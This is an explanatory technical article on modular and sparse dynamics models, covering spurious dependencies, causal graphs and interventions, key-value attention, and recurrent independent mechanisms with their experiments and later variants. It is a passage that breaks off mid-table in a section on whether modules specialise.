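# Modular and sparse dynamics models, and whether sparsity prevents spurious dependencies

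## Dynamics models, dependence and causation

A dynamics model is a function, learned from recorded experience, that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an agent's action. Many researchers call it a world model, although that term now covers much more. According to *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), reinforcement learning researchers use the term for a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, while others apply it to any general-purpose simulator that supports planning and hypothetical reasoning. Both meanings have a transition function at their core. An agent can use this function to try out actions before taking them in the world, so errors in its predictions easily lead to errors in the agent's actions.

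Most dynamics models consist of one large network in which any variable may influence any other. Some researchers have instead tried networks that are made of separate modules, keep one state for each object, or have few connections between variables. They hope that a model divided along the same lines as the world will keep working when conditions change. Whether this works depends largely on the difference between variables that help predict an outcome and variables that cause it.

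### What a dense model computes

A dynamics model estimates the probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its predictions match the next states in the data as closely as possible.

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show what can go wrong. A robot stands in a room with a wall clock and two doors, A and B, which it can open. The state has three variables: the angle of door A, the angle of door B and the time on the clock. In a dense model, every predicted variable may depend on every current variable and on the action, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 possible dependencies here. Only five of these exist in the room. Each door's next angle depends on its current angle and the robot's action, and the clock's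 next reading depends only on its current one.

A dense network could in principle learn to leave out the other seven, but it would have to set the corresponding connections to exactly zero. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many zeros this requires in recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. If such a network models $k$ independent processes, a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of its connections must be exactly zero to keep them separate, which is half for two processes and nine tenths for ten. Ordinary training has no particular tendency to produce exact zeros, and it can move connections away from zero.

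Suppose the robot gathers its data by routine. Every morning at nine it pushes door A, which swings open by ten degrees. Every morning at ten it stands idle and the door stays still. A simple model predicts the swing as

$$\text{swing} = w_1 \times \text{push} + w_2 \times (10 - \text{hour}),$$

where push is 1 or 0. In these data the two inputs are always equal, since both are 1 at nine o'clock and both are 0 at ten. Any two weights that add up to 10 therefore fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both start at zero, both receive the same change at every step, because their inputs are identical, and training ends at $w_1 = w_2 = 5$. Half of the prediction about the door now comes from the clock.

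As long as the robot keeps to its routine, the model predicts every further morning exactly, and no test on data like the training data (in-distribution data) would reveal a problem. But if the robot pushes the door at three in the afternoon (hour 15), the clock's term becomes 5 × (−5) = −25, and the model predicts that the door will swing shut by 20 degrees. The real door still opens by ten degrees. The afternoon push is an example of out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. The model also gives a wrong answer (five degrees) for a push at ten in the morning, an hour it has seen, because in training the hour always determined whether the robot pushed.

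A spurious dependency is a model's reliance on a variable that predicts the target in the training data but does not influence it. The data are as much at fault as the model. If two variables always change together in the training data, a model can split an effect between their weights in infinitely many ways, and the data favour none of them. The structure is then not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow more than one. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a model's use of such associations as a feature rather than a bug, because a model built to predict would waste information by ignoring a predictive variable unless something in training discouraged its use.

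Experiments also show the damage. Wang and colleagues trained several dense models in two simulated environments, one with ten objects that change colour and one with a robot arm at a table. They then moved objects or table markers to positions absent from the training data, and scored predictions only for the variables they had not changed. All the methods did about equally well on familiar states, but on unfamiliar ones the accuracy of the dense models fell by 60 to 90 per cent in some of the more complex cases.

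Spurious correlations remain a problem in models more recent than the small networks of 2022. *OnlineWM* (2026), a paper on generative world models, attributes them partly to the standard training objective, which rewards only agreement with observed data. To counter this, it contrasts the outcomes of different actions taken from the same state. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) traces spurious correlations to the habits of the demonstrating agents, as with the robot's morning routine, and uses interventions to break those habits.

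### Causal graphs and interventions

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, give an exact definition of influence for dynamics models. Each next-step variable is a function of the current variables, the action and random noise. A current variable $X$ is a causal parent of a next-step variable $Y$ if, for at least one setting of all the other inputs, noise included, changing $X$ alone changes $Y$. Only direct influence counts, so when a cue strikes a billiard ball that later rolls into a second ball, the cue is not a parent of the second ball's motion.

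An arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph. The room's graph has five arrows, and the transition probability splits into one factor for each variable, conditional on that variable's parents:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(A_{t+1} \mid A_t, a_t)\; p(B_{t+1} \mid B_t, a_t)\; p(C_{t+1} \mid C_t),$$

with $C$ for the clock. The split assumes that the three variables do not influence each other within a single step. A model with a spurious dependency on the clock has, in effect, an extra arrow from $C_t$ to $A_{t+1}$ that the room lacks.

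An intervention sets a variable, or alters a mechanism, from outside the system. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate it with an espresso machine whose barometer shows the pressure in the boiler. The reading $x$ predicts the pressure $y$ very well, but if someone breaks the barometer and forces the needle to zero, the pressure does not change. In the usual notation, $p(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of $y$ after *observing* $x$, and $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$ is the distribution after *setting* it. The two differ for the barometer because setting the needle gives no information about the pressure. The same is true of the clock. If someone winds it back from ten to nine while the robot stands idle, the model with two weights of 5 predicts that door A will open by five degrees, but the door does not move.

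*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, as winding the clock does, from soft ones, which change how a variable responds to its parents, as oiling a hinge does. To calculate the effect of either kind, one replaces the factor of the variable concerned and keeps all the others. A causal model can therefore predict the effects of changes that never occurred in the data, if the new factor is known.

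Passive observation often cannot determine the causal graph. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and all three graphs can produce the same observations. The problem is somewhat easier for dynamics models because arrows can run only from the present to the next step. This still leaves open which arrows exist and whether an unrecorded variable drives two that move together. Wang and colleagues approach that question with conditional-independence tests, which check whether a variable still carries information about the target once all the others are known.

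### Global and local graphs

By the definition of a parent, one rare state in which $X$ affects $Y$ is enough to put an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ in the graph. In billiards any ball can hit any other, so the global graph, which holds over all states, connects every pair of balls. This graph is correct but nearly useless, because at most moments each ball rolls by itself.

Pitis and colleagues therefore restrict the graph to a region of states. The local graph for a region keeps an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ only if $X$ still affects $Y$ there, given $Y$'s other parents. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) gives the example of two billiard balls. When the balls are far apart, neither affects the other's next state, so the local graph has no arrow between them. When they are about to collide, each ball's next state depends on the other ball, so the arrows appear. Suppose one ball rolls at 2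 metres per second towards a ball at rest, and the model predicts in steps of a tenth of a second. The moving ball covers 0.2 metres per step, so it cannot affect the resting ball's next position if the gap is 0.5 metres, but it does if the gap is 0.15 metres.

The step length also matters for the theory. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that a collision in continuous time lasts only an instant, so the states in which it happens occupy no volume, and the usual proofs, which need data that vary within each region, do not apply to it. In discrete time, every gap below 0.2 metres belongs to the collision region, so the region has nonzero volume.

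The door example can also have local graphs. Suppose doors A and B are so close that they collide when both are wide open. The global graph then gains an arrow from A to B and another from B to A, but in all other states the local graph still has only the original five arrows.

Local graphs can be used to generate more training data. If two balls are apart in each of 1,000 recorded steps, one can pair any recorded motion of one ball with any recorded motion of the other and obtain up to a million valid steps, as long as the recombined balls are also apart. Pitis and colleagues found that adding such data made reinforcement-learning agents perform significantly better. The method depends on an accurate local graph, since a missed interaction would produce steps that could never happen.

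### Independent mechanisms and the sparse-change hypothesis

In this literature, a mechanism is the rule that produces one variable from its causes, such as $p(A_{t+1} \mid A_t, a_t)$ for door A. Schölkopf and colleagues state the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism of a system leaves the others as they are, and that knowing one gives no information about another. Versions of the idea are much older than machine learning. Schölkopf and colleagues trace it to Herbert Simon and to the econometrician Haavelmo, who assumed that one equation of a system could be changed while the rest stayed fixed.

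Goyal and colleagues stress that the rules are independent, but not necessarily the variables. If the robot always opens both doors together, their angles are almost perfectly correlated, but oiling the hinge of door A still has no effect on door B.

Schölkopf and colleagues use weather stations to show why the choice of factors matters. Altitude affects temperature in the same way in Austria and Switzerland, even though the stations stand at different heights. As an invented example, suppose a high station is cold with probability 0.8 and a low one with probability 0.2, and that half the stations are high in one country but only a fifth in the other. The causal factorization, $p(\text{altitude})\,p(\text{temperature} \mid \text{altitude})$, differs between the countries only in its first factor. The non-causal factorization, $p(\text{temperature})\,p(\text{altitude} \mid \text{temperature})$,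 differs in both, because the share of cold stations falls from 0.5 to 0.32 and the chance that a cold station is high falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Both factorizations describe the data equally well, but changing only the distribution of altitudes changes every factor of the non-causal one.

This leads to the sparse-change hypothesis, which Schölkopf and colleagues call sparse mechanism shift. It holds that small changes in the data usually come from changes in a few causal mechanisms, while the others stay the same. Lei and colleagues give the example of a driver who moves to a country where cars keep to the other side of the road. The position of vehicles relative to the road's edge changes, but they still stop at red lights. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) restates the practical benefit, which is that a causal model needs refitting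 only in the part that changed, whereas a non-causal model may need refitting throughout.

The idea that a change alters only a few mechanisms remains a hypothesis about the world, and whether it is true depends on the choice of variables. For example, damp weather that swells two doors alters two mechanisms in a model that has no variable for humidity. If the model includes humidity, the same weather alters only the mechanism for humidity, and the rules for how the doors respond to it stay the same.

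### Three things called sparsity

Papers on modular models use the word "sparse" for properties that have little to do with each other.

| Property | What there are few of | Example in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | Modules that update at a given step | Only the module for door A updates while the robot pushes door A |
| Connection sparsity | Inputs on which each predicted variable depends | Door A's next angle depends on its present angle and the push |
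| Sparse change | Mechanisms that differ after the environment changes | Someone oils one hinge; door B and the clock behave as before |

Activation sparsity and connection sparsity are properties that a designer can build into a network, whereas sparse change is a claim about the environment. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020), a catalogue of assumptions that might help neural networks generalise, accordingly lists sparse dependencies and localised changes separately. The subtitle of *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) also names sparse actions, interventions and temporal dependencies separately.

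Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for another. In the network of Goyal and colleagues, modules compete to update and only a few are active at each step, but every active module may read from all the others, so activation is sparse while communication need not be. Conversely, a model with exactly the room's five arrows may recompute all three variables at every tick. The world can also have sparse connections without sparse change. For example, one damp, cold night might swell both doors and slow the clock. A spring that made each door move the other would add connections, but oiling one hinge would still alter only one mechanism.

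A model with few connections can still have the wrong ones. On the robot's morning data, a model that predicts door A's next angle from its present angle and the clock fits as well as one that uses its present angle and the push, and both have the same number of connections.

### Key-value attention

Many modular and sparse architectures pass information around by key-value attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the standard form. Each item in a set, for instance each object in a scene, has two vectors: a key, which serves for matching, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The part of the network that needs information has a query, a vector as long as the keys. Learned matrices produce all three. The output is a weighted sum of the values:

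$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The product $QK^{T}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these scores from growing with $d$. For each query, the softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

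For example, suppose that $d = 4$, the query (1, 1, 1, 1) comes from the part of a model that predicts door A, and each value is a single number.

| Item | Key | Dot product | Score (÷ 2) | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's push | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 |
| Door B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Clock | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2 |

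The output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 4 + 0.09 × 2, or about 7.8. In a transformer, the network design that *Attention Is All You Need* introduced, every item can supply a query as well as a key and a value. Goyal and colleagues instead take the queries from the modules and the keys and values from the current input.

Attention weights depend on the current keys and queries, so the same network can draw on different items in different states, whereas each unit in an ordinary layer always reads from the same inputs. This makes attention a natural way to represent a local graph. But a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The clock's key does not match the query at all, yet the clock still receives 9 per cent of the weight. If an hour not seen in training changed the clock's value from 2 to 52 but left its key unchanged, the output would rise from 7.8 to 12.3.

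Making a weight exactly zero takes an additional step. Lei and colleagues, for example, sample a yes-or-no mask for each pair of objects, which either lets information through or blocks it. If the clock is blocked and the softmax is taken over the two remaining items, their weights become 0.73 and 0.27 and the output is 8.4, whatever the clock shows.

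## Recurrent independent mechanisms: modules that compete to update

Goyal and colleagues introduced recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs) in 2019 and published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. An ordinary recurrent network has one memory state, a long vector that changes at every step. A RIMs network splits this state among several modules with separate parameters, and only some of the modules update at each step. Goyal and colleagues hoped that each module would come to handle one process, such as the motion of one ball, so that a change in that process would leave the other modules usable. In their conference slides, they reasoned that independent mechanisms lead to invariance, which leads to extrapolation.

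Splitting the state into modules removes many connections. In a network with 600 units, each matrix that links the old state to the new one has 600 × 600 = 360,000 weights. Six modules of 100 units need only 6 × 100 × 100 = 60,000. In a single network, the other five sixths of the weights would have to be zero to keep six processes separate. The modules can exchange information only through attention.

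### One time step in four stages

The input at time $t$ is a set of elements, the rows of a matrix $x_t$. A single character gives one row, while an encoded image gives one row for each position. Goyal and colleagues add a row of zeros, the null input, to form $X_t$. Each module $k$ then turns its own state $h_{t,k}$ into a query, and the rows of $X_t$ supply the keys and values:

$$q_k = h_{t,k}W^q_k,\qquad K = X_tW^e,\qquad V = X_tW^v,\qquad a_k = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_kK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

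The vector $a_k$ is the input that module $k$ receives. The null row is all zeros, so its key and value are also zero. Any weight on it therefore adds nothing to $a_k$ and only weakens the real input's contribution.

In the second stage, the modules compete to become active. The network ranks them by the weight they put on the null input and activates the $k_A$ modules with the least weight. The designer fixes $k_A$ in advance. For images, the network can rank the modules separately at each position, so that different modules read different regions.

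In the third stage each active module updates its state with its own LSTM or GRU. These are standard recurrent units with gates, learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives. If $S_t$ is the set of active modules, then

$$\tilde h_{t,k} = \mathrm{LSTM}_k(h_{t,k},\, a_k)\ \text{ for } k \in S_t, \qquad \tilde h_{t,k} = h_{t,k}\ \text{ for } k \notin S_t.$$

No information passes between modules here. Inactive modules keep their old states, which can serve as memory for later steps. The authors' implementation computes an update for every module and then masks out those of the inactive modules, so sparse activation does not save computation.

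In the last stage the active modules read from all modules, active or not, by a second round of attention. Queries, keys and values now all come from the module states, through matrices that belong to each module:

$$h_{t+1,k} = \tilde h_{t,k} + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde q_k\tilde K^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\tilde V \quad \text{for } k \in S_t.$$

To predict the next frame, the network joins the states of all modules into one vector and passes it to a single decoder.

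### A worked step with six modules

Suppose there are six modules, of which four may be active, and the input is a single element. Its value has two entries, 10 for the robot's push and 2 for the clock. The null input always scores zero, so a module with score $s$ for the real input gives it the weight $e^s/(1+e^s)$.

| Module | Score | Weight on input | Weight on null | Active | Push and clock as received |
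|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | yes | 8.8 and 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | yes | 7.3 and 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | yes | 6.2 and 1.2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | yes | 3.8 and 0.8 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | no | – |
| 6 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | no | – |

Module 4 updates even though most of its weight falls on the null input, because four modules always update. If all six had high scores, two would still not update. The number of active modules therefore does not depend on how many processes are changing.

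The last column shows a weakness that *RigLSTM* (2023), a later modular design, was designed to fix. Every active module receives the same vector, multiplied by a different factor. The push is always five times as large as the clock, so no module can take in the push without the clock at this stage. A module would have to learn to ignore the clock in its own LSTM. *RigLSTM* instead splits the input into several feature vectors, and each cell selects from them. The problem is smaller when a RIMs network has many input elements or several attention heads, which are parallel rounds of attention with their own matrices. But in the copying and digit experiments below, Goyal and colleagues used a single head for the input.

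To follow module 1 through the remaining stages, suppose each state is a single number. Module 1 starts at 1, and in place of an LSTM it adds half its old state to a tenth of the push signal, which gives 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38. Let the other five states after the third stage be 2, 1, 0.5, 3 and 4. Modules 5 and 6 have kept their old values, 3 and 4.

Module 1 now reads from all six modules. If its scaled scores are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.47, 0.17, 0.17, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. With the states themselves as values, the weighted sum is 1.63, and the new state is 1.38 + 1.63, or about 3.0. Modules 5 and 6 ranked too low to update, but they still supply 0.44 of that total.

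### Longer sequences and larger images

In the copying task, a network receives ten random digits, a stretch of blank inputs and a marker, then must reproduce the digits. Goyal and colleagues trained with 50 blanks and tested with 200. They measured cross-entropy, an error that is zero for a correct and fully confident answer. All the networks reached 0.00 at the training length. With 200 blanks, RIMs networks of five or six modules stayed at 0.00, while the error rose to 3.56 for an LSTM with 600 units and 0.54 for a transformer. It rose to only 0.13 for the relational memory core (RMC), a recurrent network whose memory cells exchange information by attention at every step. RMC lacks separate update rules and sparse activation, so its small error suggests that divided memory and attention provide much of the benefit on this task.

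The second task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the pixels arriving one at a time. Training images had 14 × 14 pixels, or 196 steps, and the largest test images had 24 × 24, or 576 steps. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly, averaged over three runs. Guessing would get about 10% right.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
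| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| RIMs, 6 of 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| RMC | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

With four active modules, the RIMs network is clearly ahead on the 19 × 19 images, although it still misclassifies six in ten of the largest images. With five active it does no better than the LSTM, and with six it has a smaller lead than with four. Generalisation therefore doesn't improve steadily as fewer modules are active. The authors report no spread across the three runs, so the dip at five could be noise, but the gain clearly depends on the number of active modules.

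### Balls, distractors and Atari games

The bouncing-balls experiment is closest to a dynamics model. Balls of different sizes and masses move in a box and collide, and the network predicts the next video frame. Most of the time each ball moves independently, which suits separate modules. Goyal and colleagues trained on scenes with four balls and tested on six to eight, and vice versa. At test time the network received 15 true frames, then predicted 35 more from its own outputs. The RIMs network had a lower error than an LSTM in both cases, and doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units barely changed the gap. In a related test, the networks trained on videos with three moving balls and were tested on one to six. The RIMs network again predicted the next frame better than the LSTM, and better than RMC, when the number of balls was new.

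In another version, an invisible "curtain" hid part of the box. The RIMs network again had lower error than the LSTM, but the LSTM could also follow a ball behind the curtain.

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* compares a RIMs agent with an LSTM agent on a task from BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks. The agent must fetch a particular object from among distractors, sees only a few squares ahead, and earns a reward only on success. With familiar distractors, the RIMs agent solved the task perfectly and the LSTM agent struggled. With kinds of distractor that had not appeared in training, the RIMs agent was no longer perfect but still did much better than the LSTM agent.

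On Atari games, the authors replaced the LSTM in a standard reinforcement-learning agent with a RIMs network, without retuning anything. Scores rose in 35 of the 41 games listed, often by a lot, for example from about 26,000 to 230,000 in Demon Attack and from about 3,000 to 21,000 in Asterix. They fell in five, most of all in Kangaroo, from 13,000 to 1,800. These scores are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the ball experiments, because the network chose actions instead of predicting the next state, and the agents were trained and tested on the same games. The authors argue correctly that an agent's data shift as it learns, but they did not control that shift.

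### Where the gains come from

Goyal and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. On the copying task, networks whose modules could not communicate failed to reach zero error even with the 50 blanks used in training, and their errors ranged from 0.56 to 5.0 with 200 blanks. Networks that kept communication but had no input attention, so that every module updated at every step, learned the task perfectly with 50 blanks but had errors between 0.2 and 2.9 with 200.

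The best result in that last group came from a network with a single module, an LSTM that could also read its own state through attention. Its error was 0.2, against 3.56 for the plain LSTM, so most of the advantage over the LSTM on this task does not require several modules.

Sparse activation accounts for a smaller but consistent part. The authors varied the number of active modules in larger networks:

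| Modules | Active | Error with 200 blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 to 6 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 6 to 12 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 14 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 6 to 20 | 0.00 |
| 24 | 22 | 0.42 |

In every case the error appears when almost all the modules are active. From such runs the authors conclude that activating 30 to 70 per cent of the modules works best. This agrees with the digit results, since four of six modules is within that range and five of six is above it. They also observed that activating too few modules made training harder and activating too many reduced the gain in generalisation.

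The advice is less firm outside these tasks. The Atari experiments used four or five active modules out of six. Five did slightly better than four according to the main text, but slightly worse according to a caption in the appendix. Both report similar results on most games.

An imitation task with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, gives a cleaner comparison. The networks learned from an expert's runs and were tested with and without noise added to the robot's joints. Without noise, all the networks earned rewards between 5,300 and 5,500. With noise, a RIMs network earned 3,800 with three of its six modules active and 2,700 with all six active, while the LSTM earned 2,500. Here almost all of the advantage over the LSTM disappeared when every module was active. A RIMs network without input attention earned 3,200, so input attention also contributed. On Atari, agents without input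 attention did substantially worse than the full network but still better than the LSTM.

Together, the ablations suggest that sparse activation is a useful constraint on some tasks, but they do not show that it works because each module learns one real process. Separate experiments on specialisation address that question.

### Few active modules, many dependencies

Sparse activation does not necessarily make communication sparse. In the worked example, each of the four active modules reads from all six, because no softmax weight is exactly zero. This gives 24 links from old states to new ones. Each of the two inactive modules depends only on its own old state, which adds two more. So 26 of the 36 possible links are present, compared with six if the modules were fully separate.

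Even the ten missing links appear over several steps. If modules 5 and 6 become active at the next step, they read from modules 1 to 4, and after two steps every module's state depends on the earlier state of every other module. The ranking also adds an indirect link, because whether module 4 updates depends on the scores of modules 5 and 6.

Goyal and colleagues mention an optional remedy, in which the communication stage also keeps only the few highest weights, so that each active module reads from a small subset of the modules. If each read from two modules besides itself, the worked example would have at most 14 links.

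The route from the modules to the prediction is also dense, because the decoder receives all the module states at once and any predicted variable may depend on any module. Even if one module had learned to follow door A perfectly, the decoder could still combine its state with that of a module that follows the clock. "Recurrent Independent Mechanisms" notes that the shared decoder can fail in a new environment even if the modules generalise, and suggests a more structured decoder as future work.

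### Which changes the experiments tested

"Recurrent Independent Mechanisms" tests RIMs on a fairly wide range of changes between training and use. Some tests had longer sequences, larger images, or more or fewer balls than in training. Others had unfamiliar distractors, a curtain hiding part of a scene, or noise disturbing a robot's joints. The paper also compares translation models trained on parliamentary speeches and news and tested on transcribed talks. The RIMs network scored 23.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 21.3 for an LSTM and 22.9 for a transformer.

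None of these experiments reversed a correlation that was present in training. Such a test would need training data with a misleading cue, like the clock in the robot's morning routine, and test data in which the cue's relation to the target broke or changed sign. Adding balls does not do this, because the rules of motion and collision remain the same and no misleading cue stops predicting the target.

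The BabyAI distractors come closest to testing for spurious dependencies, since a good agent must ignore them. But they are unfamiliar objects introduced at test time, so the experiment measures whether new, irrelevant input disturbs the agent, not whether the agent learned to rely on irrelevant input during training.

No stage of the architecture addresses that second problem either. On the robot's morning data, the training error favors using the push over the clock no more in a module than in a dense model. Gradient descent trains the queries and keys that decide the competition on that same error, so a module could even learn to become active according to the time of day.

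### Successors

Later versions changed how the modules receive information, how fast their parts learn and how they communicate. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mittal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) introduced bidirectional RIMs, or BRIMs, which stack modules in two layers. A module in the lower layer divides its attention among the null input, the current input and the upper layer's state from the previous step, so the upper layer can supply an expectation when the input is poor. For example, the attention weight on the upper layer rose when a curtain hid a ball.

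On the digit task with 24 × 24 images, BRIMs scored 51.4 per cent, against 38.1 for the original network. Nearly all of that gain came from the extra layer, since a two-layer version without feedback from the upper layer already reached 50.3. Results were more favourable to the full design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with training on 16 × 16 images and testing on 32 × 32. Plain RIMs scored 40.1 per cent, almost the same as a two-layer LSTM with attention (40.0), but BRIMs reached 52.2, compared with 43.0 for an LSTM with layers, attention and feedback. Modules therefore helped on CIFAR-10 only in combination with the other parts.

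Mittal and colleagues also tested how far such a network extrapolates. They trained it to add two marked numbers in a long stream, then doubled the length of the stream and marked more numbers. With three marked numbers, BRIMs had an error of 0.10, against 0.46 for an LSTM. With ten, the error was 11.9, lower than the LSTM's 17.2 but higher than the 9.2 of a random baseline that was given the count of numbers to add.

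*Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2021) keeps the architecture but changes the training to alternate between two loops. The fast loop adjusts the modules' parameters over short stretches of experience while the attention parameters stay fixed. The slow loop adjusts the attention parameters over stretches four times as long while the modules stay fixed. The idea is that individual skills change from task to task, but the way they connect is more stable. Swapping the two roles worked less well, and so did only lowering the learning rate of the attention parameters.

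In one test of the fast-and-slow method, agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained in small rooms, the easiest version, and then moved to larger ones without further training. In the hardest version, the fast-and-slow agents succeeded 47 per cent of the time, the LSTM agents 19 per cent and the ordinary RIMs agents 2 per cent. In this test, the original RIMs design did much worse in larger rooms than the plain LSTM it was meant to improve on. The fast-and-slow agents had essentially the same architecture as the ordinary RIMs agents, so the result also depends heavily on how the agents are trained.

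In the original design, every active module attends to every other, so computation grows with the square of the number of modules. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaced this direct attention with a few shared memory vectors. The modules compete to write to the vectors and then all read from them, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in cognitive science that specialised parts of the mind share information through a channel of limited capacity.

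The authors compared the workspace with ordinary RIMs on 36 pairs of Atari games, training on one game and then on another. With the workspace, the median score was 1.13 times that of the ordinary network on the first game and 1.11 times on the second. They also added the workspace to SCOFF, a related modular network, and measured how cleanly it separated bouncing balls on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.28 without the workspace and 0.92 with five memory vectors, but only 0.15 with two and 0.35 with ten, so the benefit of the narrow channel depended on its width.

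A workspace reduces how much information modules exchange, but it does not determine which modules influence which, because every module can read what any other module writes. If a module that tracks the clock wins write access, the clock time can reach the module for door A through one write and one read.

Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, built a world model from BRIMs for agents in 18 Atari games. The model predicts a representation of the next state, and the agent receives a reward for reaching states that the model predicts badly, so it explores without any score from the game. They report learning improvements of more than 40 per cent in some cases. Their evaluation measures how well the agents play and explore, but does not test whether the model's modules correspond to separate parts of a game.

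### How recent work regards the approach

By 2026 researchers cite RIMs mainly as a forerunner or use them as a baseline. Thornton, Shey and Su (2026) used them as a baseline in *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*. The task is to keep a running sum of digits, where only the last digit of the total counts. They trained RIMs and four other baseline architectures on sequences of 5 to 20 digits, with ten runs each and about 507,000 parameters per network, and tested them on up to two million digits. None of the 50 runs remained exact at that length, and the best, a GRU, was right 30.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Six of ten runs of their own network stayed perfect. Two of the three researchers work for the company that develops that network, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the baselines' failure is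 still informative. Idle modules can help a network copy digits across a gap, because it only has to leave its memory unchanged, but they don't help it keep a running sum, which requires a correct update at every step.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), the last of whom also worked on the original RIMs, compare ten methods. They call RIMs an "early demonstration" that separately parameterised modules can specialise in distinct mechanisms. They credit RIMs with learning mechanisms, learning structure and combining modules in new ways, but not with discovering the right variables, favouring simple explanations or having an architecture that is likely to scale.

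Posner and colleagues also criticize mixture-of-experts models, large networks that send each input to a few of many subnetworks. They argue that the subnetworks develop because they improve prediction, so they need not match the mechanisms of the system that produced the data. The same objection applies to RIMs, whose modules also learn only from the whole network's error on its task.

They consider a later design, *Compete and Compose* (2024), closer to their goal. It keeps the competition but changes what the modules compete for. It first divides a scene into objects, and its modules are rules that predict how one object changes in the presence of another. During training, every rule makes a prediction for every object paired with each possible partner, and the competition leads each rule to cover one kind of interaction. A separate component then learns to pick the rule and the partner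 for each object. A RIMs network never makes either choice explicitly, since its modules can divide the scene in any way that lowers the error.

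## Whether modules learn separate functions

A modular architecture allows each module to learn one process in the data, but training optimises only prediction accuracy. The error can be just as low if two modules share a process or one module handles two. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study, starts from the observation that the design of such networks guarantees that their modules combine, but not that they specialise. Specialisation is hard to check on natural data because the true processes are unknown, so most tests use artificial data whose rules the experimenters chose.

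### Data with known rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) ran a large test of this kind in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* to find out whether modular networks do well because their modules specialise or for some other reason, such as being easier to train.

Each of their examples follows one of $R$ rules. In the simplest version, they draw a rule number $c$ and two independent random numbers, and the network must predict

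$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

The network receives the rule $c$ and the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ but has to learn each rule's coefficients. If rule 1 has coefficients 2 and −1 and rule 2 has 0.5 and 3, the inputs (1, 2) give 0 under rule 1 and 6.5 under rule 2. In a second version, suited to attention networks, the rule determines which other items in a sequence matter and how to combine them. The third version is closest to a dynamics model. Its hidden state follows $s_n = A_{c_n}s_{n-1} + B_{c_n}x_n$, and the rule $c_n$ may switch at every step.

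Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of model with roughly the same total number of parameters. The modular ones had as many modules as there were rules.

| Model | Prediction | What sets the module weights $p_m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | $f(x, c)$ | No modules |
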